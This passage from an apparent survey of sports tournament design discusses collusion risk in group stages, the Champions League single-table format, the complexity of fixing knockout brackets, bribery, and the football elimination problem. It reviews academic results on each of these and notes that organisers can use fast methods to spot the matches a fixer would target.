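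FIFA considered banning draws and settling level matches by penalty shoot-out. Guyon estimates that if the shoot-out winner gets three points and the loser none, the risk falls only from 15% to 10% with the better schedule, and from 50% to 33% with the others. A shoot-out could also let a team choose which rival to eliminate. Suppose A beat B by one goal and lost to C by three, and B and C are level after 90 minutes. C will finish first whatever happens in the shoot-out, but A advances with C if C wins, and B does if C loses. C could therefore eliminate A by deliberately missing its penalties.

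Stronka (2024) combined two other remedies for groups of three, random tie-breaks and a schedule that depends on earlier results. Csató and Gyimesi report that the combination reduced the expected number of matches with a high risk of collusion from 5.5 to 0.26 per tournament. If B and C can only bring all three teams level on points, random tie-breaks prevent them from being certain that both will advance. Random tie-breaks don't help if A has one draw and one loss, because a draw between B and C then puts both ahead of A. Adding the schedule helps because it can make that case rarer. For example, if the winner of the first match always plays the second, A has at least one win unless the first match was drawn.

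The reduction is impressive, but achieving it would have serious drawbacks. Teams and spectators would not know the fixtures in advance, and drawing lots could eliminate a team with a better goal difference than its rivals. FIFA instead abandoned groups of three after widespread criticism and adopted 12 groups of four. Guajardo and Krumer point out in *Tournament design for a FIFA World Cup with 12 four-team groups* that this format does not eliminate the possibility of collusion, as Austria and Algeria later confirmed.

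### One table for the Champions League

The Champions League, Europe's leading club competition, replaced its groups with a single table in 2024. Previously, 32 clubs were split into eight groups of four and played each opponent in their group twice. Now there are 36 clubs, and each plays eight different opponents. The top eight go straight to the last 16, the next 16 enter a play-off for the remaining places, and the other 12 are eliminated.

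Devriesere and colleagues simulated both formats 10,000 times under each of several schedules. With so many clubs, they needed integer programming, a standard optimisation technique, to decide whether a club's prize was already certain. The table gives the average share of all matches that were not competitive:

| Type of match | Groups | Single table |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeless | 2.6% | 0.75% |
| Asymmetric | 10.7% | 5.3% |
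| Collusive | 0.12% | 0.05% |

In the last round, 58% of matches were not competitive under the best schedule for the groups, compared with 35% under the best schedule for the single table. The single-table schedule matched clubs of similar strength early in the season. Such matches often end in draws, which may keep the clubs closer together in the table before the decisive rounds.

The probabilistic model gives a less favourable result. Csató and Gyimesi find that the single table has more offensive matches in the last round, but also more defensive ones. The two studies are compatible because few matches are collusive in the strict sense when 18 are played at once and a draw rarely guarantees anything. A draw can still be almost certain to be enough, as it was for Borac Banja Luka and Omonia, who played in a similar single table. The reform therefore seems to have led to fewer matches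 that don't matter without removing the temptation to settle for a draw.

Draws have become rarer over the season as a whole. Csató and Winkelmann (2026), in *Encouraging offensive play*, report that 23% of matches were drawn over 21 seasons of the group stage, compared with 15% in the first two seasons of the single table. To explain the change, they compare what a club gains from a win instead of a draw with what it loses from a defeat instead of a draw. For a place in the last 16, the ratio of gain to loss doubled on average. About half of the increase came from the single table itself, and the other half from the smaller share of clubs that now qualify directly.

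Two seasons contain only 288 matches, and Csató and Winkelmann think a reliable test of the reform's effect will take several more years. The decline also covers all eight rounds, so it does not show how clubs behave on the last day when a draw would suit both.

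## Choosing the pairings to favour a team

In a knockout, the organiser can favour a team just by choosing the pairings. Most research assumes that the organiser knows in advance, with certainty, who would win each possible match.

### One challenger at a time

In the simplest format, one team holds the title and the others challenge it in turn, with the winner of each match staying on. An organiser who chooses the order can make any member of the top cycle champion. On the four-team table, even D wins if the order is B, A, C, D, because A beats B, C beats A, and D beats C.

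The same method works for any table. If the favourite is in the top cycle, it can reach every other team through a chain of wins, so we can sort the other teams by the number of steps in the shortest chain. The most distant teams play first and the favourite plays last. Any team two or more steps away lost to a team one step closer, which enters later, so it cannot still hold the title when the favourite enters. The favourite therefore faces a team it beats. Teams outside the top cycle can never win, because once a member of the top cycle holds the title, only another member can take it.

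A committee that votes sincerely on amendments works the same way. The three voters from the earlier sections choose D under the agenda B, A, C, D, although all three prefer B to D. If they look ahead, they choose A under the same agenda. Whoever sets the agenda therefore has more power over sincere voters than over strategic ones.

### The tournament fixing problem

D needs only one win in this sequence, while A would need three if it started. A balanced bracket removes this advantage by requiring every champion to win the same number of matches. With n teams, where n is a power of two, the champion must win log₂ n matches, which is two for four teams and seven for 128. C and D each beat only one team in the four-team table, so only A and B can win a balanced bracket.

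The tournament fixing problem is to decide whether some balanced bracket makes a given team champion. Trying every bracket is practical only for small fields. *Fixing balanced knockout and double elimination tournaments* (Aziz, Gaspers and colleagues, 2018) calculates that a field of 128, as at Wimbledon, has about 2.27 × 10¹⁷⁷ different brackets.

They also prove that the problem is NP-complete, which had been open for several years. Their proof turns a logical formula into a table of results in which the favourite can win exactly when the formula can be true. The favourite beats only log₂ n teams, so to win it must meet all of them. They arrange the other results so that a particular team must win each 16-team section of the bracket.

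Each variable in the formula has a group of 18 teams, which is two too many for one of these sections, and there are equally many groups of 14, which are two short. Two teams must therefore move out of each variable's group. Three of the group's teams stand for "true" and three for "false". The required team can win the section only if the two teams that leave both stand for "true" or both stand for "false", and this choice sets the variable's value.

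Each group of 14 has two vacancies, some of which represent clauses. Only a team whose value makes a clause true can fill that clause's vacancy, while any team can fill the spare ones. Each literal appears in at most two clauses, so two departing teams are enough to fill those clauses' vacancies. The favourite's path is therefore clear only if the chosen values make every clause true.

### Beating half the field is enough

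The problem is easy for many strong teams. Vassilevska Williams (2010), in *Fixing a Tournament*, proved that a team can win some bracket if it beats at least n/2 others and reaches every other team within two steps. In the four-team table, A and B meet both conditions. C reaches every other team within two steps but beats only one, and D meets neither condition.

The proof builds the bracket one round at a time:

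1. Pair as many of the favourite's dominators as possible with teams that beat them and that the favourite beats.
2. Pair the favourite with another team that it beats. One is always available, because the favourite has more wins than dominators.
3. Pair the remaining dominators with one another, and do the same with the remaining teams that the favourite beats. If one team is left over from each group, pair those two.

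After this round, the favourite can still reach every surviving dominator in two steps. Each surviving dominator was left unpaired in step 1, but it lost to at least one team that the favourite beats. Step 1 must have paired that team with another opponent, since otherwise it could have paired the team with this dominator. That team therefore won its match and is still in the competition.

The favourite also still beats at least half the field. If it has any dominators, step 1 includes at least one match, which ensures that the favourite beats at least n/4 of the n/2 remaining teams. Both conditions therefore hold again, and we can repeat the steps until only one opponent is left, which the favourite must beat.

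In the four-team table, these steps give B the only draw it can win, in which A plays C and B plays D in the semi-finals.

One win fewer may not be enough. Suppose the favourite in a field of eight beats three teams. One of the three beats all four of the favourite's dominators, and the other two lose to all four. Only that one team or another dominator can eliminate a dominator, so for the favourite to win, that team and the four dominators would all have to be in the same half of the draw, which has only four places. The same problem arises for C in the four-team example, because C beats only A, and A beats both B and D.

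### Other ways to qualify

A team with fewer wins can still qualify if the teams that beat it are weak. Vassilevska Williams shows that team A can win some bracket of n teams if none of the teams that beat A has more wins than A, or if each of them lost to at least log₂ n of the teams that A beats. A team can meet the second condition with a poor record. Suppose that, in a field of 16, A would lose 11 of its 15 round-robin matches, but the four teams it beats would each beat all of the other 11. The organiser can make A the winner by having it play one of the four in the first round and putting the other three in sections of two, four and eight teams, which they will win before meeting A in later rounds.

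Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015), in *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?*, combine these conditions. A team that reaches every other in two steps can win some bracket if we can divide its dominators into three groups, any of which may be empty:

- a group with fewer members than the number of teams that the favourite beats;
- teams that each lost to at least log₂ n of the teams that the favourite beats;
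- teams with no more wins than the favourite.

Every Copeland, Slater and Markov winner can win some bracket, because each beats at least half the field and reaches every other team within two steps. The bipartisan set can include a team that cannot win any bracket, such as C in the four-team table. Kim and colleagues also give tables in which the uncovered teams and the possible bracket winners hardly overlap. Winning a knockout is therefore weak evidence of a team's strength if somebody chose the bracket to suit the team.

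A team that needs three steps to reach some opponents is in a much worse position. Kim and Williams, in *Fixing Tournaments for Kings, Chokers, and More*, describe a team that beats every opponent except *b* and *c* but still cannot win. Only *a* beats *b*, only *b* beats *c*, and *a* beats no other team. So *a* can eliminate *b* only in the first round, which leaves no team that can eliminate *c*.

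*The Role of Degrees and Acyclic Neighborhoods* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an eight-team counterexample to a condition that Kim and Williams had stated for teams that reach everyone in two steps. Under this condition, a favourite with fewer than n/2 wins could be made champion if the teams it beats could eliminate enough of its dominators in separate matches. In the counterexample, the favourite beats three teams, and these can eliminate three of its four dominators in separate matches. But a champion of eight teams needs three wins, so the favourite has to play all three teams itself. One of them would have to reach the final by winning a half that also contains three dominators, and none of them can. Kim and Williams also used the condition to prove a theorem about teams that need three steps, so that proof is incomplete.

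### How large a field an organiser can solve

Kim and Williams prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if the favoured team beats only a quarter of the field and every team it loses to also loses to some team that the favoured team beats. They also give a method whose running time for n teams grows roughly as 2ⁿ rather than with the number of possible draws. It finds which teams could win a bracket within each smaller group, then combines pairs of groups. There are 65,536 groups to consider with 16 teams and about four billion with 32, so an exact answer is realistic for a small cup but not for a draw the size of Wimbledon's.

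Larger fields are manageable if the favourite has few dominators. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament*, show that if a favourite with k dominators can win a large enough field under some bracket, it can win under one that eliminates all the dominators in the first k rounds. The organiser therefore needs to find only k separate mini-brackets of 2ᵏ teams that together contain all the dominators and are each won by the favourite or a team it beats. The organiser can then arrange the other teams freely, because the favourite beats everyone it could still meet. With two dominators, the organiser looks for two mini-brackets of four teams, whether the field has 16 teams or 128.

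Other methods are fast when the table is close to a strict order of strength, with only a few upsets. But Liu and colleagues prove that the problem remains NP-hard even when deleting a single result would leave the favourite itself in no cycle. It also remains NP-hard when the teams that the favourite beats form a strict order and the teams that beat the favourite form another.

### When upsets are common

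These worst cases may be rare in practice, so researchers also study random tables. In the model described earlier, the weaker team wins each match with probability p. If p is too small, the weakest team will not have enough wins to win the title under any bracket. With 128 teams and p at 2%, it would have between two and three wins on average, but it needs seven.

Kim and colleagues prove that once the upset probability p exceeds a constant multiple of log n/n, every team almost certainly has a bracket that it would win, and the organiser can find one quickly. To make a weak team win, their proof puts it in one half with some strong teams that it beats. Those teams eliminate its rivals, while another strong team that it beats wins the other half. The proof needs a constant of at least 64, so p would have to be above one half for any field smaller than 1,024. The theorem therefore has little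 bearing on ordinary cups, although smaller upset rates may be enough in practice.

The theorem also requires the organiser to know which upsets will happen. Vassilevska Williams points out that the weakest team has very little chance under a bracket chosen before the results are known. With 128 teams and p at 30%, it has to win seven matches at 30% each, a chance of about 0.02%. Results for random tables therefore describe an organiser with perfect information, who has far more power than any real one.

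### Forecasts that may be wrong

A more realistic organiser knows only each team's probability of winning each match. Suppose every result in the four-team table has an 80% chance of happening as forecast. B's chance of the title then depends on the draw:

| Semi-finals | B's chance of the title |
|---|---|
| A v C, B v D | 54.4% |
| A v D, B v C | 25.6% |
| A v B, C v D | 16.0% |

A random draw would give B a 32% chance, so the organiser can add about 22 percentage points by choosing the best draw for B. D's chance is at most 16%. An organiser with imperfect forecasts can therefore help a strong contender much more than an outsider.

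For a given draw, we can compute each team's chance of winning in about n² steps. Finding the best draw for a team is NP-hard, and Aziz and colleagues show that even approximating the team's best chance is hard. When every result is certain, that chance is either zero or one, so any method that came within a fixed factor of it would also solve the exact problem.

Two brackets that both make the favourite the predicted champion can differ greatly in how sensitive they are to errors in the win probabilities. According to Suksompong, if each probability is wrong by a small amount ε, the favourite's chance can fall by an amount proportional to εn under one bracket but only to ε log n under another. An organiser would therefore prefer a bracket in which the favourite's path depends on few other results.

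### Seeding and public draws

Many competitions restrict the bracket by seeding the best players so that they cannot meet early. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2022), in *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds*, give the example of men's professional tennis events with 32 players and eight seeds. The top two seeds cannot meet before the final, the top four cannot meet before the semi-finals, and none of the eight can meet before the quarter-finals. Only about one in 1,050 possible draws satisfies these rules, but that still leaves roughly 10²³ to choose from.

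Seeding can prevent a win that would otherwise be easy to arrange. Suppose the favourite beats everyone except z, and only y beats z. If y and z are the top two seeds, they cannot meet before the final, so z always reaches it and the favourite cannot win. With at least four seeds, the favourite can be prevented from winning even if it is one of the top two. For example, if y is the third seed and loses to everyone but z, it goes out before it can meet z.

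With only two seeds, a seeded team that reaches everyone in two steps can still win some bracket if it beats at least n/2 + 1 others. With any number of seeds, the favourite can win some bracket if every team that beats it loses to at least n/2 of the teams the favourite beats. Manurangsi and Suksompong also prove that the problem remains NP-complete with seeds, and that in large random tables where upsets are common enough, every team can almost certainly still win some permitted bracket. Seeding therefore prevents this manipulation for some tables, but not in general.

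A public draw is a stronger safeguard, because an organiser who draws the bracket honestly at random cannot choose the pairings. However, the organiser may still influence the outcome by choosing the seeds. Suppose the organisers of a four-team cup seed two teams, keep them apart in the semi-finals and draw the rest at random. If every match follows the four-team table, B's chance depends on which teams they seed:

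| Seeded teams | B's chance of the title |
|---|---|
| None | 1/3 |
| A and B, or C and D | 1/2 |
| A and D, or B and C | 1/2 |
| A and C, or B and D | 0 |

Seeding A and B, the two teams with the most wins, seems fair and also helps B. Seeding A and C removes the only draw in which B can win. The organiser has little room to favour a team through the pairings if the draw is public and the seeds come from a ranking published before entries close.

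### Bribing opponents as well

An organiser who can also bribe teams to lose can make any team win with log₂ n bribes, whatever the bracket, by bribing every opponent it meets. Often far fewer bribes are enough. If a team beats n/2 − 1 others, the organiser can put all of them in its half of the draw and bribe only the other finalist. For example, D can win the four-team cup if it plays C in the semi-final and A is bribed to lose the final.

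Finding the cheapest plan is hard in general. Kim and Williams prove that the problem remains NP-hard when the organiser may bribe up to any fixed fraction, less than one, of log₂ n teams. For random tables with an order of strength, *Bribery in Balanced Knockout Tournaments* (Konicki and Vassilevska Williams, 2019) shows that bribing a number of top teams proportional to log n is enough to let any team win. This is no fewer than the simple method requires, but the result identifies the teams to approach. Suksompong describes methods that turn one successful plan into another, which would help if a team refused the bribe or the original plan looked too suspicious.

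A public draw offers little protection against bribery, because the organiser can wait until the bracket is known. If the draw pairs B with C and A with D, B will reach the final without help and needs only A to lose on purpose.

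## Finding the matches to fix

When B needs only A to lose a final, the match to fix is obvious, but a round-robin of 20 teams has 190 results, and it may not be obvious which of them to change. If working this out were hard enough, the difficulty might deter match-fixing. Russell and Walsh, in *Manipulating Tournaments in Cup and Round Robin Competitions*, trace this idea to work on elections by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, under modest assumptions, every voting system is open to manipulation, but voters may be unable to compute how to do it.

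### Can a team still finish first?

The calculation starts from the elimination problem, the problem of determining whether a team can still finish first. *This House Proves that Debating is Harder than Soccer* (2016) credits B. L. Schwartz with a fast method for baseball, where every game has a winner. His 1966 method treats wins as a flow through a network.

Suppose our four teams play each other twice, and the first half of the season produced the four-team table. In the second half, D has beaten A and lost to B, so four matches remain: C v D, A v B, A v C and B v C. If D beats C, it finishes with three wins, the most it can reach. It can then finish first, perhaps jointly, only if no other team finishes with more than three.

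| Team | Wins so far | Further wins it can take without passing D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 |

The network has a starting point, a point for each of the three matches without D, a point for each of the three rivals, and a finishing point. The starting point sends one win to each match, and each match passes its win to one of its two teams. Each team passes its wins to the finishing point along a link whose capacity is the number in the last column. D can still finish first if and only if all three wins can reach the finishing point. Standard algorithms can check this in polynomial time, and they never need to split a win between two teams because the capacities are whole numbers.

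In this case, B has no spare capacity, so A and C must both beat B. A then has no spare capacity either, so C must also beat A. All four teams finish with three wins, and D shares first place.

Now suppose A wins the next match, against C. A and B then have three wins each and still have to play each other, so one of them will reach four. D can reach only three, so it is out, even though no team has more than three wins yet. Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026) restate Schwartz's general result in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* that a team is out exactly when some group of rivals is certain to average more wins than the team can reach. Here, A and B will have at least seven wins between them, an average of 3.5, which is more than D's maximum of three.

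Kevin Wayne later proved that a single threshold of wins determines which teams are eliminated. After A beats C, the threshold is four wins. C can also reach only three, so it is eliminated.

### Three points for a win

The same method worked for football when a win earned two points and a draw one. Every match divided two points between the teams, as 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2, so the network could send two units through each match and split them any way. With three points for a win, some splits no longer correspond to a result, because the network could send two units to one team but no result earns two points.

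Bernholt, Gülich and colleagues proved in *Football Elimination is Hard to Decide Under the 3–Point–Rule* that the problem is NP-complete when a win earns three points. They first count every remaining match as a draw, then ask which matches have to end differently. Changing a draw to a win gives the winner two more points and the loser one fewer.

Suppose a rival is one point above our team's final total. The rival has to lose a match, which lifts an opponent that was level with our team to two points above our team. That opponent must then lose two matches, which lifts two more teams, and so on. Under the old rule, the winner gained only what the loser gave up, so a one-point surplus could move from team to team but not grow.

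Bernholt and colleagues use this avalanche to represent a logical formula. Each variable has a tree of teams, and the team at the top can avoid finishing above ours only by losing to one of the two teams below it. This choice sends the avalanche down one half of the tree and sets the variable to true or false. Each clause has a team that must lose to one of three teams at the bottom of the trees, which is possible only if the avalanche missed at least one of those three teams. Our team can therefore finish first exactly when the formula can be true.

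Kern and Paulusma (1999), in *The New FIFA Rules Are Hard*, found the dividing line for all systems that award fixed points for a loss, a draw and a win. The problem takes polynomial time in three cases and is NP-complete in all others:

- A draw earns the same as a loss. All the remaining matches between rivals can then end in draws, which give them as few points as possible.
- A draw earns the same as a win. Draws then only help the rivals, so we can ignore them and use the win-or-lose network.
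- A draw earns exactly halfway between a loss and a win, so every match shares out the same total.

The problem is easy for chess, which awards half a point for a draw. It is hard for football and for the board game Stratego, which awards six points for a win and one for a draw. In *The computational complexity of the elimination problem in generalized sports competitions* (2004), Kern and Paulusma extended the result to sports with more than three possible results and to different points for home and away teams. The problem is easy only if each match divides a fixed number of points and every whole-number split is possible. Volleyball leagues that split three points 3–0 or 2–1 meet this condition.

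Bernholt and colleagues show that football's problem is still NP-complete when each team has at most three matches left, but takes polynomial time when each has at most two. With at most two matches left, the remaining matches link the teams into chains and loops. A team at the end of a chain has one match left, and we give it the best result it can have without passing our team, since this leaves its opponent with as few points as possible. We then move along the chain. For a loop, we try all three results of one match, each of which leaves a chain.

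### Which matches to throw

Russell and Walsh turn the elimination problem into a method for match-fixers. They give a coalition more power than in earlier sections, because its members may also lose on purpose to outsiders. In a competition without draws, the method has three steps:

1. Keep every result in which the winner is outside the coalition.
2. Treat every match that a member of the coalition would win as unplayed.
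3. Ask whether the favoured team can still finish first.

Suppose B and D want C to win the four-team table. They can change B's wins over C and D, and D's win over C. If only B throws its match against C, A and C tie for the lead with two wins each. If D also throws its match against C, C is undefeated.

The same point systems are easy and hard here as in the elimination problem, so the method is fast for win-or-lose sports and chess but not for football. For win-or-lose sports, Russell and Walsh can also find the smallest set of matches to throw, which would save on bribes and attract less suspicion. Coalition members first throw matches to the favoured team where this helps, because each such loss also takes a win from a rival. Every other reversed result then has a weight of one in the network, and a standard algorithm finds the flow with the lowest total weight.

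Preventing a particular team from winning is easy under any point system. For each rival, we check whether the coalition can get that rival to finish above the team. One such rival is enough, so the coalition doesn't need to limit the other rivals' points.

### Possible and necessary winners

We can ask the same question about other rules. A team is a possible winner of an unfinished table if the rule selects it for at least one way of completing the results, and a necessary winner if the rule selects it for every way of completing them.

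Suppose A v C and C v D are the only matches left, and the other four results are those in the four-team table. If A beats C, A finishes undefeated. If C beats A, the result of C v D determines whether C ties with the leaders and whether D stays in the top cycle.

| Rule | Necessary winner | Other possible winners |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A | B, C |
| Top cycle | A | B, C, D |
| Uncovered set | A | B, C |

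Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2012), in *Possible and Necessary Winners of Partial Tournaments*, show that both questions take polynomial time for all three rules. For the uncovered set, we can test a team's best case by letting it win all its remaining matches, then letting the teams it beats win theirs against the rest. If D beats C and C beats A, D reaches A in two steps but cannot reach B, so D is not a possible winner. In the worst case, the team loses all its remaining matches, and the teams that beat it win theirs against the rest. A passes this test because it still reaches C through B.

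It can be harder to decide whether a given set of teams could be exactly the set of winners. This takes polynomial time for the Copeland rule and the top cycle but is NP-complete for the uncovered set. The Banks, Slater and TEQ rules are hard even when the table is complete, so they are at least as hard when results are missing.

### The margin of victory

The margin of victory measures how many results a fixer would have to change. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2019) defines a winner's margin as the fewest reversals that would remove it from the winning set. A losing team's margin is minus the fewest reversals that would bring it in. If C had beaten B in the four-team table, C would have shared the lead with A, so its margin under the Copeland rule is −1. For every team in that table, reversing a single result could change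 whether it wins under the Copeland rule, the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set.

Japan had a margin of two in its pool at the 2026 World Baseball Classic under all four rules. Reversing any single result would have left Japan among the winners, but Korea would have been undefeated if it had beaten both Japan and Chinese Taipei. A margin of two is the largest possible with five teams. In a tournament with n teams, the best team apart from a given winner beats about half of the remaining teams, so reversing at most n/2 results makes it undefeated.

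The table gives the difficulty of finding the margin and the largest number of reversals that can be needed. Halves are rounded down and logarithms are rounded up.

| Rule | Finding a winner's margin | Finding a loser's margin | Most reversals to remove a winner | Most reversals to bring in a loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copeland | Polynomial | Polynomial | n/2 | n − 2 |
| Top cycle | Polynomial | Polynomial | n/2 | 1 |
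| Uncovered set | Polynomial | Slightly worse than polynomial | n/2 | log₂ n |
| Banks set | NP-hard | NP-hard | n/2 | log₂ n |

The calculation for a member of the uncovered set is short enough to do by hand. We choose a target team and count the routes that reach it in one or two steps. No two of these routes share a match, so we must reverse one match on each. A reaches B only by beating it directly, so reversing that match is enough to remove A. For the top cycle, routes can have any length, and the calculation becomes another network-flow problem.

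To bring a team into the uncovered set, we look for a few extra wins that would mean every other team has lost either to it or to a team it beat. With 20 teams, five extra wins are always enough, so there are at most 16,663 sets of opponents to try. The problem becomes NP-hard if some results cost more to change than others.

The last column of the table favours the Copeland rule. In a 20-team league whose results follow a strict order, the bottom team would need 18 reversals to share first place, but only one, against the champion, to enter the top cycle. However, joint Copeland winners always have a margin of one, so the margin cannot separate A from B on the four-team table. Under the other rules the margin can separate winners, and Brill and colleagues show that a team's margin is never smaller than that of a team it covers.

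Voting rules can also use the size of each majority. In simulations, *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (2024) finds that as the number of candidates grows, the highest margin of victory falls on average under Split Cycle, a recent voting rule, but rises under the Borda rule. The paper suggests avoiding Split Cycle where bribery is a danger.

### The results that settle the outcome

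A minimal support is a set of results that makes a team a necessary winner, but would not if any result were left out. To remove that team from the winners, a fixer has to change at least one result in every such set. An organiser can therefore confirm the champion by verifying only the results in one such set.

Supports for the Copeland rule are usually larger than the n − 1 results that are enough for the top cycle or the uncovered set. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* shows that the smallest one has exactly n − 1 results if the winner is undefeated, and otherwise (n − 1) times the number of matches the winner lost. This is because every other team must have at least as many losses as the winner, and each result gives one team a loss. In the four-team table, A lost once, so it needs only the three results that also prove it is uncovered. In a 20-team league, a champion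 that won 15 of its 19 matches needs 76 of the 190 results.

Contet and colleagues apply the same idea to losing teams. Under the Copeland rule, ten defeats are enough to rule out a team in a 20-team league, because it can then win at most nine matches and the average is 9.5. For a team with fewer defeats, we also need to show that some rival won more matches. If that rival beat the team, 19 results are enough, and otherwise the number is 19 or 20. They conjecture that finding a smallest set of such results takes polynomial time for the Copeland rule.

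The top cycle can need far more results. To show that a team is outside it, we need a group of other teams that each beat every team outside the group, and with 20 teams this can take 100 results.

Supports are short proofs, but finding the winners takes more information. Suksompong reports Palash Dey's result that, for the Copeland, top cycle, uncovered set and Banks rules, any method must in the worst case look up a number of match results proportional to n².

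### Does the difficulty protect real competitions?

Computational difficulty doesn't protect sports that count wins from manipulation, because the network method is fast for a league of any size. Football's three-point rule makes the problem NP-hard, but real leagues are small. In the last round, a group of four has two matches and nine combinations of results, while a 20-team league has ten matches and 59,049 combinations, which a laptop can check one by one. With two rounds left, Bernholt and colleagues' method for chains and loops is fast for a league of any size.

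The tables in the hardness proof also look nothing like those of a real league. The smallest formula of the required kind that cannot be satisfied has eight clauses, and turning it into a football season takes 408 teams. Smaller leagues may still produce hard cases, but the proof gives no reason to expect them.

Places below first are harder in theory. S. Thomas McCormick proved that deciding whether a team can finish in the top k is NP-complete even without draws, if k can be any number. But when k is small, we can try every choice of the teams that finish above ours. For a top-four place in a 20-team league, there are 969 ways to choose those three teams. In a win-or-lose sport, we let the three win all their remaining matches against the others and use the network for the rest. Kern and Paulusma use the same idea for the bottom places.

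General-purpose software can deal with the remaining cases. *Evaluating Competitiveness in UEFA's New Champions League Format* (2025) uses a formulation by Ribeiro and Urrutia that gives each match three yes-or-no variables, one for each result, exactly one of which must be "yes". The software then minimises the number of clubs that finish above a given club. The *Proceedings of the 2024 XCSP3 Competition* (2024), from a contest between general-purpose solvers, also lists football standings among the test problems. The online service SABIO answers supporters' questions in a similar way. *A Constraint Programming Approach for n-Day Lookahead Playoff Clinching in the NHL* (2026) applies related methods to North American ice hockey and cites earlier work on American basketball and South Korean baseball.

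Worst-case hardness therefore offers real competitions almost no protection. It would matter more for a very large competition that used the Banks set or TEQ, but no major league does. Match-fixers have more trouble predicting other results, finding willing partners and avoiding detection than working out which matches to fix. West Germany and Austria needed only simple arithmetic in 1982, as did the sumo wrestlers who were one win short of eight. Fast methods are probably more useful to organisers than to fixers, because organisers can use them before each round to identify the matches a fixer would want to change.
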